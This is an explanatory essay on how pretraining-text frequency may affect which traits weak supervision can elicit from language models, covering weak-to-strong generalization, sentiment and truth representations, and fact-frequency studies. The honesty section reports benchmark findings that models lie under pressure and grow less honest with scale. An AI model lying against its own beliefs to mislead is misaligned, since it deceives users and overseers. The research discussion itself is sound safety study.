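# How pretraining text shapes which safety and capability traits weak labels can bring out of a language model

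## What the hypothesis says and the terms it uses

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of its training, the network processes an enormous body of text, mostly from the web, called the pretraining corpus. At each point it estimates which token (a word or a piece of a word) comes next, and training adjusts its weights to give the actual next token a higher probability. The network at the end of this stage is called a base model. A base model continues whatever text it receives, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, as in an exam paper. Developers turn a base model into an assistant through post-training, which is further training on demonstrations of good answers, on people's preferences between answers, or on rewards.

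Pretraining text often contains implicit labels for sentiment and truth, even though nobody has annotated it for either. A film review that calls the plot a mess will probably not end by urging readers to buy a ticket, so a network predicts the ending better if it can tell hostile reviews from friendly ones. The ending is therefore an implicit label for sentiment. Corrections posted under a forum answer similarly label its factual correctness. According to *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), this signal is strong enough that methods which seem to improve a model without any labels are actually semi-supervised when pretraining is counted as part of the process.

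Implicit labels for sentiment, topic and factual correctness are common across the web, but the refusals and harmlessness norms of AI assistants are recent and make up a small share of the text. (Harmlessness means that an assistant's answers do not cause harm or help others cause it, as judged by a stated policy or human raters.) Under the hypothesis, if a model most readily uses the concepts labelled most often in its pretraining text, imperfect supervision should bring out sentiment or correctness more easily than harmlessness. This matters because people may only be able to supervise very capable models imperfectly.

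Prevalence is how often a concept, or text that depends on it, occurs in the pretraining corpus. Elicitation is getting a model to apply a concept or skill it already has, rather than teaching it a new one. Salience is how readily a model uses a concept when given little or ambiguous guidance. Researchers have no agreed measure of salience.

An experiment by Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, shows why salience and prevalence need separate names. They built pairs of poems in which exactly one poem mentioned the sun, and counted that poem as the better one. A base model then had to work out the labels by itself from the instruction to judge which poem was better, and it did no better than chance. The word "sun" is common on the web, and the model could surely have sorted the poems by it on request. But nothing in the corpus ties the sun to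 a poem's quality, so the concept was not salient for that question. Salience depends on how often text connects a concept to the kind of judgement the model has to make, which a word count can miss.

### A weak supervisor and a strong student

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the standard way to study imperfect supervision in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They wanted to know what happens when humans supervise models more capable than themselves. Since such models did not exist, they used a small model in place of the human supervisor.

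1. Train a small model on correct labels for some task, then have it label fresh examples. Its predictions, mistakes included, are the weak labels.
2. Train a much larger base model on those weak labels. This is the strong student.
3. Train another copy of the larger model on correct labels. Its score is the ceiling.

The result is a single number, the performance gap recovered (PGR), which EleutherAI, a research group that repeated the experiment on open models, writes as

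$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak}}$$

Suppose the weak supervisor gets 70% of test questions right, the student 78% and the ceiling model 90%. The gap between supervisor and ceiling is 20 points. The student closes 8 of them, so its performance gap recovered (PGR) is 8/20 = 0.4. A student with the same accuracy as its supervisor scores 0, one that matches the ceiling scores 1, and one that does worse than its supervisor scores below 0.

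The training objective rewards the student for matching the weak labels, but a student that matched them perfectly would copy every mistake and score 0. Suppose a small model labels film reviews and misreads sarcasm. The student could fit its labels with the rule "this review is positive" or the rule "this review looks positive to a reader who misses sarcasm". The second rule fits the labels better. But if pretraining has made the first much easier to reach, a short round of training will tend to land there, and the student will correctly label sarcastic reviews that its supervisor got wrong. In EleutherAI's Bayesian description, the labels are better evidence for the supervisor's crude heuristics, but the student starts with a higher prior on the truth. The hypothesis concerns where that prior comes from.

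*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes the idea more exact with a theoretical model. It represents each input as a vector with *d* dimensions. The pretraining data vary a little in every direction and more strongly, by an amount λ, along one direction **v**. The concept being labelled has its own direction **v**\*, and the overlap ρ = |**v**·**v**\*| measures how well the structure of the pretraining data matches it. A model that starts from random weights has an overlap with **v**\* of only about 1/√*d*. If the concept is hard enough and the number of examples is proportional to *d*, this model learns almost nothing even from correct labels. If pretraining starts the model close enough to **v**\*, weak labels move it closer until the supervisor's bias stops further progress. Success requires a detectable λ and a large enough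 ρ. Loosely, λ corresponds to prevalence, and ρ to the fit between what the corpus emphasises and the desired trait.

Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, assume a more modest head start. In their model, pretraining has narrowed the target down to a subspace of *s* dimensions, and weak labels supply the exact direction within it. The number of examples needed grows as *s*^(3/2) and does not depend on *d*. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, with *d* = 10,000 and *s* = 100 this is on the order of 1,000 examples, compared with at least on the order of 10,000 for a learner with no head start. This comparison gives a fairly precise meaning to the difference between eliciting and teaching.

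Both papers analyse very simple networks on idealised data. They show that what pretraining supplies can determine whether weak labels work, but they assume this head start without deriving it from any particular kind of text, so the hypothesis has to add the link between the text and the head start.

PGR needs careful interpretation, especially in comparisons between traits. It becomes erratic when the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling is small. With a supervisor at 70% and a ceiling at 72%, one point of noise in the student's score moves PGR by 0.5. EleutherAI had to set aside four of its 25 datasets because all its models scored almost perfectly on them. PGR also depends heavily on the training method. In an experiment described in Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), two researchers spent a week tuning earlier methods on a set of chat preferences and reached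 a PGR of 0.23. A team of AI agents then found methods that reached 0.97 with the same two models, though their best method gave no significant gain when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 at production scale. A low PGR for a trait therefore partly reflects the method, and a fair comparison between traits has to use the same method and models.

The ceiling, which Burns and colleagues interpret as everything the strong model learned about the task in pretraining, can also include what the model learns from the correct labels. If a company's policy on medical advice contains distinctions that appear nowhere in the pretraining corpus, the ceiling model will learn some of them from the correct labels, and the student, with worse labels, will not. PGR will then be low even though there was little to elicit. This hardly matters for sentiment classification, but it might matter a lot for the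 house rules of an AI assistant.

### Where the question came from

Burns and colleagues tested their procedure on 22 standard language tasks, on chess puzzles, and on reward modelling. A reward model is a network that predicts which of two answers a human rater would prefer; developers use its scores to train the assistant. Weak labels often recovered half of the gap on the language tasks, but only about a tenth in reward modelling. The team lists the cause of this difference as an open problem, along with the question "What is a good definition of 'salience'?"

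The hypothesis is one possible explanation for the poor result in reward modelling, but there are others that don't involve the pretraining text. A rater's preference can depend on accuracy, usefulness, tone or harm, so preference labels may not follow any single concept that a model could pick up. The labels are also noisy. Because safety is only one part of a preference, the poor result is at best indirect evidence about safety traits.

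In the same paper, Burns and colleagues raise a concern they call pretraining leakage, which is close to the hypothesis. The pretraining corpus implicitly contains human supervision. For example, it very probably includes, in some form, simple science questions like those in one of the test sets. The strong models had therefore already been trained on examples of human-level performance on many of the tasks, which may have made that performance artificially easy to elicit. A future model's superhuman skills would not be demonstrated in its pretraining text, because no human has them. Burns and colleagues conjecture that such latent abilities are harder to elicit, and warn that their results could therefore be too optimistic.

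They were comparing today's models with future ones. The hypothesis applies the same reasoning to different traits within one model. If leakage helps, it should help most with the traits that leak most through the pretraining text, so sentiment and school science should benefit more than the norms of AI assistants.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* reports an experiment in which AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, supervised vision models pretrained with DINO, a method that learns from images without any labels. The DINO models still did much better than AlexNet. So, at least in vision, weak supervision can work even when the model has not seen the labels in any form during pretraining. The hypothesis is therefore too strong if it says that only explicitly labelled concepts can be recovered, but it can still say that explicit labelling makes concepts easier to recover.

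Leakage also changes over time. The models in the 2023 experiments shared GPT-4's pretraining data, most of which predates the release of ChatGPT and the many assistant transcripts that followed. The pretraining data of a 2026 base model contains far more text about how assistants behave, so an asymmetry between traits that existed in 2023 could have shrunk since.

### Three links, and what would break them

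Put as a chain, the hypothesis has three links.

1. Text statistics shape salience. The more often the corpus supplies implicit labels for a concept, the more readily the model uses it. A rare concept that base models use as readily as common ones would count against this. Stronger evidence against it would come from an experiment that added or removed text about a concept before pretraining and found its salience unchanged.

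2. Salience shapes what weak labels recover. With the same strong model and equally accurate supervisors, PGR should be higher for the more salient concept. Two equally salient concepts with very different PGRs would break this link, as would an intervention that raised a concept's salience and left its PGR where it was.

3. Safety traits therefore lag capability traits. A safety trait that weak labels recover as fully as sentiment or factual correctness, under the same conditions, would break this one.

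The claim that weak labels recover a concept because it is salient is circular if the only evidence of its salience is that weak labels recover it. Testing the claim requires a measure of salience that does not use weak labels, and the candidate measures capture different things.

The final step, that safety traits therefore lag, has a different problem. It relies on the unstated premise that safety traits are the rare ones in the corpus. That is plausible for the stock phrases of a chatbot's refusal, but not for insults, threats and arguments about right and wrong.

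Some evidence already points against the hypothesis. Wen and colleagues had the base model behind Claude Sonnet 4 generate its own preference labels, trained a reward model on them, and used that reward model to train an assistant. This assistant scored higher on chat and safety, but lower on mathematics and coding, than one whose reward model was trained on production-quality human labels. If harmlessness were harder to bring out of a base model, we would expect the reverse. The evidence is inconclusive because the experiment involved no weak supervisor and no ceiling, a separate reward model did the grading, and a base model from 2025 may well have learned from plenty of assistant text.

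*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested a base model on datasets in which two concepts competed, with one of them named in the prompt. Most methods found whichever concept was more salient, regardless of the prompt. On statements by politicians, they found political leaning rather than factual correctness. On comments from news sites, they found toxicity rather than the other properties that the researchers asked for. So correctness, supposedly one of the easy concepts, can be less salient than a competing concept, and toxicity, which is surely a concept about harm, can be more salient. The term "safety trait" therefore seems to cover things that behave quite differently.

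### Honesty, recognising harm and declining

At least three things go by that name.

The first is honesty, which people often confuse with accuracy. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently when nothing pushes it towards a falsehood. A model is accurate when its belief matches the facts, and it lies when, under pressure, it contradicts its belief in order to mislead. Across 27 models, accuracy rose strongly with training compute (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty fell (−0.60). *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) similarly distinguishes dishonesty from incompetence, and adds that honesty has no operational definition where researchers cannot tell what a system assesses to be true.

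An experiment in which weak labels teach a model to mark statements true or false provides evidence about accuracy, which counts here as a capability trait. It doesn't show whether the model would report what it has worked out. That question hardly makes sense for a base model, which continues text by liars and honest people alike and has no consistent point of view of its own.

Recognising harm means classifying a request or comment as dangerous or abusive or not, while declining is something an assistant does in reply. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that the two are separable inside three chat models with seven or eight billion parameters. One direction in the models' internal activations tracks whether a request is harmful, and another tracks whether the model will refuse it. To test whether the directions had different effects,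 the researchers took harmless requests, such as how to kill the lights in a room, and appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm. The models, which would normally answer no, tended to answer yes when their activations were pushed along the harmfulness direction, but still answered no when pushed along the refusal direction. A model can therefore judge a request harmful and comply, or judge it harmless and refuse. All three models had been through post-training, so the experiment cannot show how much of the harm concept came from pretraining.

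These traits also respond differently to weak supervision. *Generalizing Trust* (2025) reports that fairness and robustness can pass from a weak model to a strong one, but that privacy showed no sign of doing so.

The hypothesis is therefore more plausible for some of these traits than for others. People have long described things as cruel or dangerous in writing, so the corpus should contain many implicit labels for harm. But an example of an assistant refusing needs a speaker who is an AI system, a user with a request, and a policy about which requests to decline. Almost no text from before 2022 has all three, and the policy differs between companies and changes from year to year. If safety traits do lag because of what is on the web, the lag should be largest for refusal.

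## How predicting text teaches a model sentiment, topic and truth

A network predicts text better when it can tell hostile reviews from friendly ones. A short calculation shows how much better, and why the benefit over a whole corpus depends on how common the concept is.

### What a concept is worth in bits

When a model gives probability *p* to the token that actually comes next, its loss at that point is −log₂ *p* bits. A probability of 1/2 costs 1 bit and a probability of 0.9 costs only 0.15. (Developers usually use natural logarithms, which changes the unit and nothing else.)

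Suppose that half of all reviews are positive, and that at some point in a review the next word is either "loved" or "hated". Positive reviews have "loved" there 90% of the time and negative reviews 10% of the time. A model that ignores sentiment can do no better than 50/50, at an average cost of 1 bit. For a model that knows the sentiment, the average cost is

$$-0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx 0.47 \text{ bits}$$

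so it saves about 0.53 bits at that slot.

In practice the model has to infer the sentiment from earlier words, so it saves nothing at the first slot. But sentiment here has only two possible values, so not knowing it in advance reduces the total saving by at most 1 bit per review. Tracking sentiment across *k* slots therefore saves at least 0.53*k* − 1 bits, or about 9.6 bits for 20 slots. A hidden property is worth tracking only when it affects the same text in more than one place, so tracking sentiment saves nothing in a review with only one slot.

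Training lowers the average loss over the whole corpus, so we also have to multiply the saving by the share of documents where the concept matters. If one document in 20 is a review of this kind, tracking sentiment saves 0.48 bits per document on average. A norm that affects 20 word choices just as strongly, but in only one document in 100,000, saves about 0.0001 bits on average, or 5,000 times less. Both shares are invented for illustration. A network has limited capacity and training time, so it will probably learn the common concept first, because that concept affects its weight updates far more often.

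This calculation predicts the order in which a model learns concepts, but it doesn't set a cutoff below which the model never learns them. The rare norm still saves 9.6 bits in each document where it matters, so a large enough model may well learn it eventually. The calculation also assumes that the model learns each concept from scratch. The model might need very little text about a rare norm to learn it if the norm combines common concepts, such as danger and politeness.

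### The sentiment neuron

The best-known early example is *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, in which Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) of OpenAI trained a multiplicative LSTM, a type of recurrent network, on 82 million Amazon product reviews, about 38 billion bytes of text. The network read one byte (roughly one character) at a time and kept a running summary of the text in 4,096 numbers, or units. Its training objective was only to predict the next byte, not to identify sentiment. Training took a single pass through the reviews and about a month on four graphics processors.

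To find out what the network had learned, the team froze it, ran labelled sentences and reviews through it, and fitted a linear classifier to the final values of its units, with a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful units to zero. One of the units that contributed most corresponded directly to sentiment. On IMDB film reviews, its values fell into two well-separated groups, one for positive reviews and one for negative. A threshold on this unit alone classified 92.30% of the reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for all 4,096 units together, so nearly everything the network had kept about sentiment was in this one unit.

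On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a standard set of sentences from film reviews, the classifier needed only about a dozen labelled examples to match some earlier systems trained on the full dataset. With all the sentence labels, it reached 91.8%, against a previous best of 90.2%. The dozen-example result is a fairly pure case of elicitation, because so few sentences can only indicate which of the network's existing concepts the experimenter has in mind, not teach it what sentiment is.

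Radford and colleagues then set the unit's value by hand while the network generated text. When they fixed it at +1, the network wrote enthusiastic reviews of trousers and hammocks. When they fixed it at −1, the network mostly wrote complaints about broken or ill-fitting products, though some of these reviews still contained praise. They suggest this may be because the corpus had more than five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews.

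The network did much worse outside product and film reviews. On Yelp's reviews of businesses, its accuracy levelled off after about ten labelled examples, and roughly 10,000 times as many raised it by only a little over one percentage point. With the full dataset it reached 95.22%, slightly below the 95.64% of a linear classifier using only counts of short word sequences. The researchers point out that hospitality, location and atmosphere matter in restaurant reviews but don't come up in product reviews. The network also had no clear advantage in judging whether a sentence was subjective.

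The Amazon network was worst at judging how closely two image captions were related in meaning. Its scores had a correlation of 0.79 with human ratings, compared with 0.86 for skip-thought vectors, an earlier method that learned from books. On sentences from film reviews, the Amazon network reached 86.9% accuracy and skip-thought vectors only 77.3%. We'd expect each method to do better on different material if the training text determines which concepts a model represents well. But the two methods also differ in architecture and training objective, so this is weak evidence at best.

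Radford and colleagues call it an open question why the concept appeared in such a clean form. They guess that sentiment is a strong predictor of the words in a review, which agrees with the calculation above. They had also chosen a corpus in which almost every document expresses an opinion. Predicting text is clearly enough to produce a concept of sentiment with a corpus like that, but most web pages aren't reviews.

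### Sentiment in models of general web text

At each token, each layer of a transformer produces a long vector of numbers called activations. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) tested whether sentiment corresponds to a direction in the space of these vectors, with positive text at one end and negative text at the other. They studied GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of transformers trained on broad collections of text.

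Researchers used a clustering algorithm to split a model's activations for 30 positive and 30 negative adjectives into two groups, without labels. The line between the centres of the two groups gave a sentiment direction. Four other methods, some of which used labels, found similar directions. Although it came from 60 English adjectives, the direction also picked out emotionally loaded words in random web text and in the opening of *Harry Potter* in French. It responded to negation as well. In "You never fail", "fail" starts out negative in GPT-2's early layers and becomes positive a few layers later.

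The models also use this direction. Tigges and colleagues tested a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on film reviews that contained at least one comma and that the model had classified correctly, so its accuracy started at 100%. When they removed the sentiment direction from the activations at every token and layer, accuracy fell to 62%, compared with 50% for guessing. Removing random directions changed accuracy by less than 1%.

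Removing the sentiment direction only at the commas lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points. A comma has no sentiment of its own, so the model must have been storing a summary of the preceding words there to use later. We would roughly expect this from the calculation in bits, since knowing the sentiment helps only when the model carries it forward to later words.

The researchers suspected that their single sentiment direction might split into more specific kinds of sentiment. In *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) found evidence of something similar in Llama, Mistral and Gemma models. They used GPT-4o to write matched positive and negative accounts of 221 events, such as a restaurant changing the time of a reservation. GPT-4o described each event in four tones and for four kinds of audience.

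All three models had a robust shared sentiment direction. The difference between positive and negative texts, averaged over many events, pointed in nearly the same direction (a cosine similarity of 0.95 to 0.98, where 1 means the same direction). But the shared direction accounted for only 17 to 30% of the squared difference between a typical individual pair of texts. Part of the rest varied systematically with tone and audience, so the difference between a complaint and praise is slightly different when both are formal than when both are casual.

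That seems natural for a concept learned from text, because people complain to companies and to friends in different words. It may also matter for weak supervision, since labelled examples that are all formal might bring out a version of sentiment that fits formal writing best. Du and colleagues did not test this, and their texts were machine-written, so the size of the effect in ordinary writing is uncertain.

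Almost every document has a topic, and the topic affects most of its nouns and verbs. For paragraphs after the word "goalkeeper", words like "penalty" and "corner" are more likely. In the calculation, topic therefore has many slots and a share of documents close to one. Researchers could recover topics from text long before large language models existed. Radford and colleagues mention topic models, a statistical technique from the early 2000s that found themes such as art and education in collections of text.

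### How text could label truth

Factual correctness is harder to learn from predicting text than sentiment is. A hostile review stays hostile, but a false sentence about vaccines is seldom followed by a note saying so, because the writer usually believes it and carries on. Corrections and fact-checking sites cover only a small part of the web. Tracking truth therefore helps a model predict text only if the truth of one statement helps predict another.

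Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, propose that a model learns about truth from the sources of its training text. The US Centers for Disease Control and the conspiracy site InfoWars both publish on many subjects, and a source that is reliable on one subject is more likely to be reliable on others. Reliable sources also tend to share features such as a formal style. A model that groups these sources together has what the researchers call a truthful persona. It can then predict what one of them would write on a subject, even if it has not seen that source cover the subject before.

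The first test of this used Alpaca, a Llama model trained to follow instructions, and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. A linear probe on Alpaca's activations predicted better than chance whether an answer would be truthful, before the model began answering. The probe's F1 score, a measure of accuracy that balances false positives and false negatives, peaked at about 65%. Something in the question, perhaps its style or a false assumption, was already pushing the model towards a truthful or untruthful answer.

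Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned Alpaca on truthful answers to 80% of the questions and tested it on the rest. An automatic judge rated 39% of its answers as truthful before training and 74% after. Human raters' figures rose from 32% to 58%. Training on untruthful answers reduced the automatic score to 10%. Since the training and test questions had no facts in common, the model can't have learned the new answers from the training examples. Training on ordinary trivia questions did not help.

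A model could score higher on TruthfulQA just by learning to say "no" more often, because that is the right answer to many of the questions. On a separate set of misconceptions, truthful training raised the score only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error. Alpaca had also already been through post-training, so we can't attribute all of its behaviour to web text.

The same researchers studied the cause more directly by training small transformers from scratch on each of two corpora of made-up arithmetic. Each operator had a true meaning and a false one, so "3 op 2" could equal 5 (addition) or 1 (subtraction). Several "agents" wrote the equations, and each equation was marked with its author. In one corpus, some agents mostly used the true meaning of every operator and others mostly used the false one. In the other, each agent was truthful about some operators and wrong about the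 rest, with little overlap between agents.

When the corpus contained consistently truthful agents, the model extended an agent's habits to an operator it had never seen that agent use. Without such agents, it often failed to do this and gave false answers even for the most truthful agent. The corpus without them also contained true answers for every operator, but nothing linked those answers across operators. For the first link of the hypothesis, this means that how often true statements occur may matter less than whether the same sources tend to make them.

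Another result from the arithmetic world helps explain why eliciting truth might be easy. Just before a model answered, linear probes could recover both the true and the false answer from its activations, whichever kind of agent it was imitating. Fine-tuning such a model to be truthful would only need to change which answer it gives. But these models had an explicit tag for the author, while a real model has to infer the author from the text.

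### How a truth direction can form

Style may explain part of this, because a model could learn that formal prose goes with certain claims without representing truth at all. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues removed style altogether in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) to test whether a model would still learn to separate true from false.

Their training examples have four tokens, for example "France, Paris, Japan, Tokyo". With probability ρ, both attributes are correct. Otherwise, both are random choices from a set of *A* possibilities. The first pair therefore reveals whether the second will be right. A model that tracks this has no loss on the last token of a true sequence, and a loss of log₂ *A* on a false one, or (1 − ρ) log₂ *A* on average. For large *A*, a model that knows the facts but doesn't track truth has an average loss of

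$$-\rho\log_2\rho-(1-\rho)\log_2\frac{1-\rho}{A} = H_2(\rho)+(1-\rho)\log_2 A$$

where *H*₂(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ) is the uncertainty about whether the sequence is true. Tracking truth saves exactly this amount. That comes to 1 bit if half the sequences are true, but only 0.08 bits if 99% are.

In experiments with ρ = 0.99, a one-layer transformer memorised the facts within about 1,000 training steps. For thousands of steps after that, it predicted the correct attribute even in false sequences. Around step 7,500, true and false sequences fairly abruptly became linearly separable in its activations, and the model became less confident after a false first pair.

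Ravfogel and colleagues also worked out how this simple network does it. The network combines the attribute it predicts with the one in the text. When the two match, their contributions largely cancel, leaving a shorter vector than when they differ. Normalisation then rescales the vectors to the same length, which makes the next prediction sharper after a match and flatter after a mismatch.

The separation still appeared when 99.9% of the sequences were true, but it took longer. Tracking truth then lowers the prediction loss by only about 0.01 bits, so a very small improvement can be enough to produce the separation. But the toy network had almost nothing else to learn, while a real model has to learn thousands of other things at the same time.

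The researchers tested whether false statements cluster in natural text, using 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labelled each mention of an event. About 2.1% of the mentions were labelled certainly false. Two mentions from the same article were both false about twice as often as chance would predict (0.09% of pairs compared with 0.044%).

This clustering is real but helps prediction very little. On these figures, knowing whether one mention is false reduces uncertainty about whether another is false by roughly 0.0003 bits. Labels of this kind also record whether an article presents an event as having happened, so many of the "false" mentions are probably accurate reports of something that didn't take place, like a cancelled strike. Websites surely differ more in reliability than news articles do, and that difference would provide a stronger signal, but we can't estimate how strong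 from the news data.

Full-size models behave as the co-occurrence idea predicts. When Llama-3-8B completed a statement about the language someone speaks, the correct answer was about 4.5 times less likely after two false sentences than after two true ones. Adding a "true minus false" vector to the model's activations tended to raise that probability again, so the truth direction affects what this model writes.

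The evidence for the toy network's mechanism is weaker. Pythia-6.9B's ability to complete facts rose from under 1% at training step 1,000 to 82% at step 80,000. Over the same period, a probe for whether the preceding statements were true improved from chance (an AUC of 0.5) to an AUC of 0.80, where 1 is perfect. The two rose together, with no sudden second phase, and normalisation did not seem to produce the separation between true and false statements. Larger models probably have other ways to arrive at it.

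At least in the toy network, a model must learn a fact before it can detect that a statement contradicts it. The truth signal would then be weakest for obscure facts, so correctness would also depend on how often particular facts appear in the corpus.

### When the common answer is wrong

But misconceptions are common too. If a myth about sugar and hyperactive children appears more often than its correction, a model that follows frequency will learn the myth. TruthfulQA was designed around this problem. According to Joshi and colleagues, early tests found that models repeated human falsehoods and that larger models were generally less truthful, although later work found that the trend reversed beyond a certain size.

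Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested the objection by training small transformers from scratch on mathematical problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In some corpora the errors were random, and in others they consistently followed a single false rule, which is a reasonable stand-in for a misconception.

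He then measured the probability a model gave to the correct solution, as a share of the total it gave to that solution and every error the generator could have produced. A model that reproduced the frequencies in its corpus would score 50%. With random errors, a model with 86 million parameters scored 59%. With the consistent false rule, it scored 49%, so it showed no preference for the truth. Models of up to 3 billion parameters gave similar results.

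The model's preference then depended on how common the false rule was. The model preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs when the false rule made up 60% of the corpus, and in 90% when it made up 80%. Frequency didn't have the same effect for random errors. With four different random errors for every correct solution, the model still assigned the correct one 36% of the probability, well above its 20% share of the corpus. Unlike careless mistakes, which vary from person to person, a shared misconception leads people to the same answer.

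These results come from one author's small models, mostly on synthetic mathematics, and the models did slightly favour the truth over one other type of consistent false rule. Krestnikov has also withdrawn the first version's claim that models favour truth in proportion to how hard the errors are to compress, because his own control experiments failed to support it. But it is hard to dismiss the basic finding that nothing about predicting text favours truth over a consistent falsehood that is equally common.

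The persona account is consistent with this and can still explain why truth is often recoverable. In Krestnikov's corpora, nothing like a shared author or publication connected the correct solutions. On the web, though, a person who believes one medical myth is more likely to believe others, and a textbook that contradicts one will probably contradict the rest. A model can therefore learn both the popular answer and the answer that careful sources give. How often each appears in the training text may determine which one the model gives by default, as with Alpaca's 39% on TruthfulQA, and a modest amount of training can then switch it to the other.

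This only works if some identifiable group of sources gets the answer right. Joshi and colleagues accept that a model could not be truthful about a subject if its corpus contained no true statements about it. In the toy model of Ravfogel and colleagues, "true" means the attribute that most often goes with a subject, so a mistake that nearly everyone makes would count as true. Pretraining text therefore labels something closer to agreement with reliable sources than to truth itself, and the two differ when those sources are wrong.

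None of these experiments used a weak supervisor, but they suggest that a strong student would correct a supervisor's careless mistakes, because those follow no pattern that a simple rule could reproduce. They also suggest that the student would be less likely to correct a mistake that appears across a large body of text, because pretraining has already given the student a concept that fits it.

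## How the frequency of a term or fact affects what a model learns

If tracking a common concept reduces a model's prediction loss more than tracking a rare one, then how often a concept appears in the pretraining corpus should predict how well the model learns it. Researchers have mostly tested this on numbers and on facts about named people and places, because those are easy to find in billions of pages.

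### Arithmetic and trivia

In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (2022), Razeghi, Logan and colleagues counted how often each integer appears in the Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection of English documents. They then gave arithmetic questions to three models trained on the Pile, the largest being GPT-J, with six billion parameters. Each multiplication question paired a number below 100 with one between 1 and 50. The researchers ranked the first numbers by frequency and compared accuracy on questions with the most common tenth and the least common tenth.

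With two worked examples in the prompt, GPT-J got 36% of the multiplication questions right overall, but its accuracy was 78 percentage points higher on the common numbers than on the rare ones. On addition it got 88% right, with a gap of 17 points. It was over 20 points better at multiplying by 24 than by 23. Even the "rare" numbers occur millions of times in the Pile, so the gap can't be due to GPT-J having hardly seen them.

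These are correlations, and small numbers are both more common and easier to multiply. Awad, Elshehaby and colleagues, in *Pretraining Numerical Frequency and Number-Line in Language Models*, model how integer counts decline with size as a power law. Comparing 24 with 23 largely removes the effect of size, but 24 also has more factors.

In one task, converting decades to years, the gap between frequent and rare terms almost disappeared. GPT-J was nearly perfect after eight examples, probably because the task only requires putting a zero at the end of the number. Frequency may matter less when a simple rule covers every case. If so, a rare norm that follows easily from common concepts might not need many examples of its own.

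In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) measured how often a fact appears in pretraining text by counting the documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer. For a question about where Dante was born, they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence, using software that links names to database entries. They tested BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, on a large set of trivia questions. It answered 25% correctly when about 10 documents in the English part of its corpus linked the question to the answer, and more than 55% when about 10,000 did. Accuracy therefore rose by roughly 10 percentage points with each tenfold increase in documents.

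The difficulty of the questions probably doesn't explain why models did worst on those with the fewest relevant documents, because people who could read the relevant Wikipedia text did best on them. The documents counted also have to mention both names in the question. The number mentioning either one, such as Dante or Florence, predicted accuracy across all questions, but not among questions whose two names appeared together fewer than five times.

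*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports a similar relationship in several languages for OLMo, a family of models with public training data. Across six checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), the chance of recalling a fact rose with the logarithm of its frequency. The relationship appeared early and strengthened as training went on.

### When a relation becomes linear

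A correct answer shows that a model can recall a fact, but not how the model represents it. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) examines how models represent relations such as "plays the instrument", which connects a subject (Miles Davis) to an object (the trumpet).

When a model reads "Miles Davis plays the", one layer contains a vector **s** for Miles Davis, and a later layer contains a vector **o** from which the model predicts "trumpet". The computation in between is nonlinear. The relation still counts as linear if a single matrix *W* and a single vector **b** approximate that computation well for nearly every musician:

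$$\mathbf{o} \approx W\mathbf{s} + \mathbf{b}$$

The test has three steps.

1. Run the model on eight examples of the relation, each in a prompt that also contains other completed examples.
2. For each one, compute the matrix of derivatives ∂**o**/∂**s**, which describes how a small change in **s** would change **o**. The average of the eight matrices is *W*, and the average of **o** − (∂**o**/∂**s**)**s** is **b**.
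3. Take other subjects and use *W* in reverse to calculate a change in **s** that should turn "trumpet" into, for example, "piano". Make the change and check whether the model now predicts "piano".

The researchers call the success rate in the last step causality. They measured it for 25 factual relations, including countries' capitals and people's mothers, and counted how often each relation's subjects and objects appeared together in the training text. Causality was highly correlated with this count (*r* = 0.82). Relations had a mean causality above 0.9 when the average count for their subject-object pairs passed a threshold, which depended on the model.

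| Model | Corpus | Average co-occurrences per pair |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | The Pile | 1,097 |
| OLMo-7B | Dolma | 1,998 |
| OLMo-1B | Dolma | 4,447 |

The published abstract reverses the order of the first two, giving about 1,000 for OLMo-7B and 2,000 for GPT-J. An earlier workshop version, *The Mutual Relationship between Corpus Frequency and Linear Representations in Language Models*, gives a range of 1,000 to 2,000 for both. The team also counted the two corpora by different methods, so comparing the two OLMo models is safer than comparing either with GPT-J.

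Merullo and colleagues then examined OLMo checkpoints from 41 billion to 2 trillion tokens of training. Relations that had passed the threshold by 41 billion tokens were very likely to be linear already, so repeated exposure seems to matter more than the length of training. But the threshold is an average over a whole relation, and some relations below it are linear too. The team also compared existing models without changing their training text, so something else that common relations share could explain why they are linear.

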